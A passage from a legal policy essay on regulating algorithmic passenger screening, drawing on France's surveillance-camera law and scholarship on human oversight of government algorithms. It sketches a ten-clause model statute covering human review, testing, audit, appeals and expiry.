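The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the 2026 law in August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). La Quadrature du Net warns in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that authorizations renewable every three months could become almost permanent. The July text does not require quarterly renewal for places at permanent risk.

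The evidence gave Parliament little reason to expand the experiment. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026) quoted an evaluation that found that performance varied between uses and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain. Another deputy told an Assemblée committee that the 2023 law had left too little time to prepare for the 2024 Games, and that continuing the experiment would help establish what the technology could do. This is a fair argument for a longer trial, but it does little to justify adding permanent sites before the results are known.

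The law's bans on face recognition and on links to other data survived every extension of its end date. Both are simple prohibitions, so anyone who wanted to remove them would have had to propose it openly. The requirement of human control is vaguer, because article 10 does not say what the person watching the alerts must see or know.

### Four views of what the law should add

American scholars disagree about how much new law is necessary. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing constitutional and administrative law can accommodate most government use of machine learning. They say an agency that uses a program does not give its power away, because officials must still define the program's goal in mathematical terms. Courts also judge procedures partly by how many errors they produce, so an accurate program can strengthen an agency's case.

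This is persuasive where an agency soon learns whether the program was right, as when it predicts which restaurants will fail a hygiene inspection. A screening agency seldom learns whom it missed. Robodebt also used a mathematically exact method and was still unlawful. But Coglianese and Lehr mainly asked whether current law permits these tools, and one can agree that it does and still want a statute to set limits.

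Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the old protections were no longer adequate for automated decisions. Programmers can accidentally change a policy when they turn it into code, and nobody outside the agency gets to comment on the change. In Colorado, programmers had built hundreds of incorrect rules into a benefits system. Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems, test the systems and make the code public, and that officials who hear appeals explain how far they relied on the computer. Audit trails would suit security screening well, but public code would not, because it could show an attacker which bookings avoid a search.

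*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several jobs that a human can do in an automated system, such as correcting errors, taking over when the machine fails, giving reasons, treating people with dignity or slowing the process down. A law that only requires "a human" may achieve none of these, because each needs a different design. An officer who is there to correct errors needs the file and enough time, while one who is there to hear the traveller needs to meet the traveller and have the authority to let them go.

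Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could get approval.

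The evidence from screening gives more support to requiring proof that human review works than to assuming that it fails. Screeners in simulations dismissed many correct alarms, but European reviewers of passenger matches rejected five of every six wrong matches. Since human review works in some settings and fails in others, a legislature has good reason to make each agency test its own. Coglianese and Lehr could point out that agencies do not have to prove that unaided officers work before employing them, but those officers do not examine every booking in the country, as an automated system can.

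### A model statute: purpose and powers

Suppose a country with 20 million air passengers a year wants software to check their bookings before departure. Its Aviation Security Agency expects the software to select about 100,000 people a year for a bag search and to refer another 2,000 to officers, who may question them or refuse to let them board. The ten clauses below sketch the Act the country would need.

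> Clause 1. The Agency may use the tool only to find people who may endanger an aircraft. The tool may use only the booking data listed in the Schedule. It may not use data that reveal a person's ethnicity, religion, politics, health or sexual orientation.

A closed list avoids the problem in Bridges, where one loose category let police watch almost anyone. It also stops the agency from buying a tool for one purpose and gradually using it for others. But it will sometimes force officers to ignore a useful lead. If customs officers want to search the same bookings for drug couriers, they must persuade the legislature first. The ban on sensitive data also makes discrimination harder to detect, so the Act should let the auditor in clause 9 use such data, but only for testing.

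> Clause 2. The tool may select a passenger for a bag search or refer a passenger to an officer. It may produce no other result. The Agency may not reduce ordinary screening for a passenger because the tool did not select them.

The first half copies the French idea of limiting the output, so a score can't be used at a visa office or on a later flight. The second half borrows from the American cargo rule, so an attacker the tool misses still goes through the checkpoint like everyone else. But the agency can't offer faster lanes to passengers who look safe, which may make the second half more expensive, because shorter queues save money every day.

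### Whose decision it is

> Clause 3. An officer makes every decision that clause 4 reserves to a person. When a rule selects a passenger for a bag search, the director who approved the rule is taken to have ordered the search.

Clause 3 prevents the agency from arguing that nobody decided, and it gives a court someone to question. Its deeming provision is small, but it attributes the search to a person who chose the rule. A director who must answer for 100,000 searches may approve fewer rules than the agency would like. That is partly the purpose, although an overcautious director could also reject a good rule.

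> Clause 4. Only an officer may question a passenger about a referral, refuse boarding, detain anyone or pass a referral to another body. The officer must first have the data the tool used, an intelligible reason for the referral, and the time and authority to reject it. The officer must let the passenger respond where practicable. To refuse boarding or detain someone, the officer must record a ground other than the tool's output.

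This clause gives the officer two of the jobs that Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe, correcting errors and hearing the traveller, along with what each job requires. It addresses token review, in which an officer accepts an unexplained score after ten seconds. A model that cannot give an intelligible reason could not make referrals, even if it were more accurate than written rules. Some attackers might escape questioning as a result, but they would still face the search and the checkpoint.

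Reviewing referrals would take a modest amount of staff time because most selections lead only to a search. If an officer spends 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 referrals, the work takes about 670 hours a year, less than half of one full-time post, though airports would need someone available at all hours. Reviewing all 100,000 bag searches at the same rate would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 20 posts, and most reviews would last longer than the search.

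The clause would be wrong for an explosives scanner, where an alarm should lead to a physical check that no officer can cancel.

### Tests before use and after changes

> Clause 5. The Agency may use the tool only in a trial of up to six months until it has shown the auditor that (a) the tool's selections lead to dangerous items more often than random selection does, and (b) officers reject planted wrong referrals and accept planted correct ones at the rates set by regulation. The Agency must publish a summary of the results.

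Paragraph (b) makes Green's demand a condition of use. The test includes correct referrals because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If officers reject 180 of 200 planted errors, their true rejection rate for such errors is probably between about 85% and 93%, which is precise enough to be useful.

The trial in paragraph (a) has to be large. In a hypothetical trial, searches of 10,000 selected passengers find 60 dangerous items and searches of 10,000 random passengers find 20. This gap of 40 is good evidence that the tool works, because a useless tool would rarely produce a gap of more than about 18. With only 1,000 passengers in each group, the same rates would give six items and two, a difference that chance could easily explain.

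Searching 10,000 people at random to obtain a comparison is a burden, although agencies already search some passengers at random. The larger weakness is that most people who carry dangerous items are not terrorists, so although the trial can expose a useless rule, it cannot prove that a rule would catch an attacker. For example, a rule that picked out hunters who had forgotten they were carrying a knife could pass the trial without making an attack any less likely.

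> Clause 6. Nobody may put a new rule, threshold or software version into use until it has passed every test in clause 5 that the change could affect. In an emergency, the director may, after a shorter test, approve a change for 30 days, and may extend that approval only with the auditor's consent. Only an Act may add a purpose or a kind of data.

Without this clause, a supplier could replace the tested software the day after approval. The last sentence covers cases like Secure Flight, which, after its review had ended, began predicting which passengers were safe. Full tests take months, so the agency would make small improvements less often. An attacker might benefit from the delay, so the director needs the emergency power. The auditor controls extensions because a director who used that power every month would defeat the clause.

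### Records, reasons and audit

> Clause 7. For each selection, the Agency must record the rule and version used, the data, the output, what the officer saw, the officer's reason and what any search found. Within seven days of the flight, it must delete data on passengers whom the tool did not select, but may keep a copy without names for testing.

This clause addresses the failure that Canada's watchdog found in officers' manual selections, and it lets the agency withdraw rules whose searches find nothing. But the records would hold information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and someone could steal or misuse it.

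The British judges in Bridges hoped that the law would require the near-instant deletion of unmatched faces, which was then only described in a policy. Clause 7 makes deletion a legal requirement but allows more time, because the agency needs old bookings to test new rules. Removing names makes travellers harder to identify, but an unusual itinerary can still reveal who someone is.

> Clause 8. If the Agency refuses to let someone board, it must give them, within 30 days, a summary of the reasons specific enough for them to answer. If it has not decided an appeal within 120 days, the refusal ends. On a further appeal, a court must see the whole file and appoint a security-cleared advocate to challenge the secret parts. Anyone the tool selects for a search may complain to the auditor, who must check whether the rule was lawful.

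The statute should prevent vague summaries and redress programmes that correct names without ever reviewing a rule. The time limit comes from Canada's no-fly law. A backlog could let someone board an aircraft whom the agency had good reason to stop, so the legislature has to pay for enough staff. The agency may also have to drop a case when it cannot write a usable summary without exposing an informant. Complaints about searches would cost much less to handle, but a passenger would learn only that the auditor had checked.

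> Clause 9. An auditor appointed by the legislature may inspect the tool, its rules and all records, and must publish a report each year. Anyone who withholds or falsifies records commits an offence. The auditor may order the Agency to suspend a rule. The minister may override the order for 60 days by giving the legislature written reasons.

The offence is included because of Robodebt. The royal commission found that some officials had acted to mislead the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The Australian government responded with a bill that created a duty to assist investigators and a penalty for withholding help, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The bill made an exception where access would put the security of records at unacceptable risk. Such an exception could cover nearly everything in a security agency,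 so clause 9 has none. The auditor's staff would therefore need clearances and secure premises.

The auditor's power to suspend a rule is harder to justify, because the minister, not the auditor, answers to the public for an attack that the rule might have prevented. The minister can therefore override a suspension, but must do so in writing.

### Expiry

> Clause 10. This Act ends four years after it comes into force. One year before that date, the auditor must report to the legislature on what the tool found, whom it burdened and whether a simpler method would work as well.

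An end date forces the agency to ask for its powers again, after the legislature has seen results. The drawbacks are that suppliers charge more when a contract might end early, trained staff leave, and a legislature that is busy in the fourth year could let a useful programme lapse.

France's experience suggests that an expiry date alone achieves little. Deputies had an evaluation with mixed results, but Parliament still prolonged and expanded the experiment. A legislature usually cannot stop a later one from doing the same. But it can have the auditor report a year before the vote, and its own rules of procedure could require separate votes on prolonging the programme and expanding it. If France's Parliament had voted separately, members who wanted more time to test the cameras could have supported that without also accepting the new sites.

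### What to leave to regulation

The Act should specify what may happen to a passenger and who is responsible for it. Regulations are better suited to matters that engineers or airports will need to adjust often.

| Clause | Left to published regulation |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and data | Technical format of the booking data |
| 2. Powers of the tool | Where and how staff carry out bag searches |
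| 3. Decision-maker | Which posts may decide, and their training |
| 4. Human review | Screen design, minimum time per file, hearings by telephone |
| 5. Tests | Sample sizes and the rates that officers must reach |
| 6. Changes | Which tests each kind of change requires |
| 7. Records | File formats and security measures |
| 8. Reasons and appeal | Forms, languages and advocates' fees |
| 9. Audit | Clearances and the timetable of inspections |
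| 10. Expiry | Nothing |

The agency can keep its rules, thresholds and planted test cases secret from the public if the auditor and the courts see them. German judges might want the general criteria published, and the agency could meet that by naming the types of behaviour its rules consider without saying how the rules combine them.

The Act should set a minimum for the rates required under clause 5, for example that officers must reject at least four in five planted errors, and allow regulations only to raise it. Otherwise, a minister under pressure to launch the programme could use regulations to set the rates so low that any group of officers would pass. No study shows that four in five is the right figure, so the legislature would have to revise it after the first trial.
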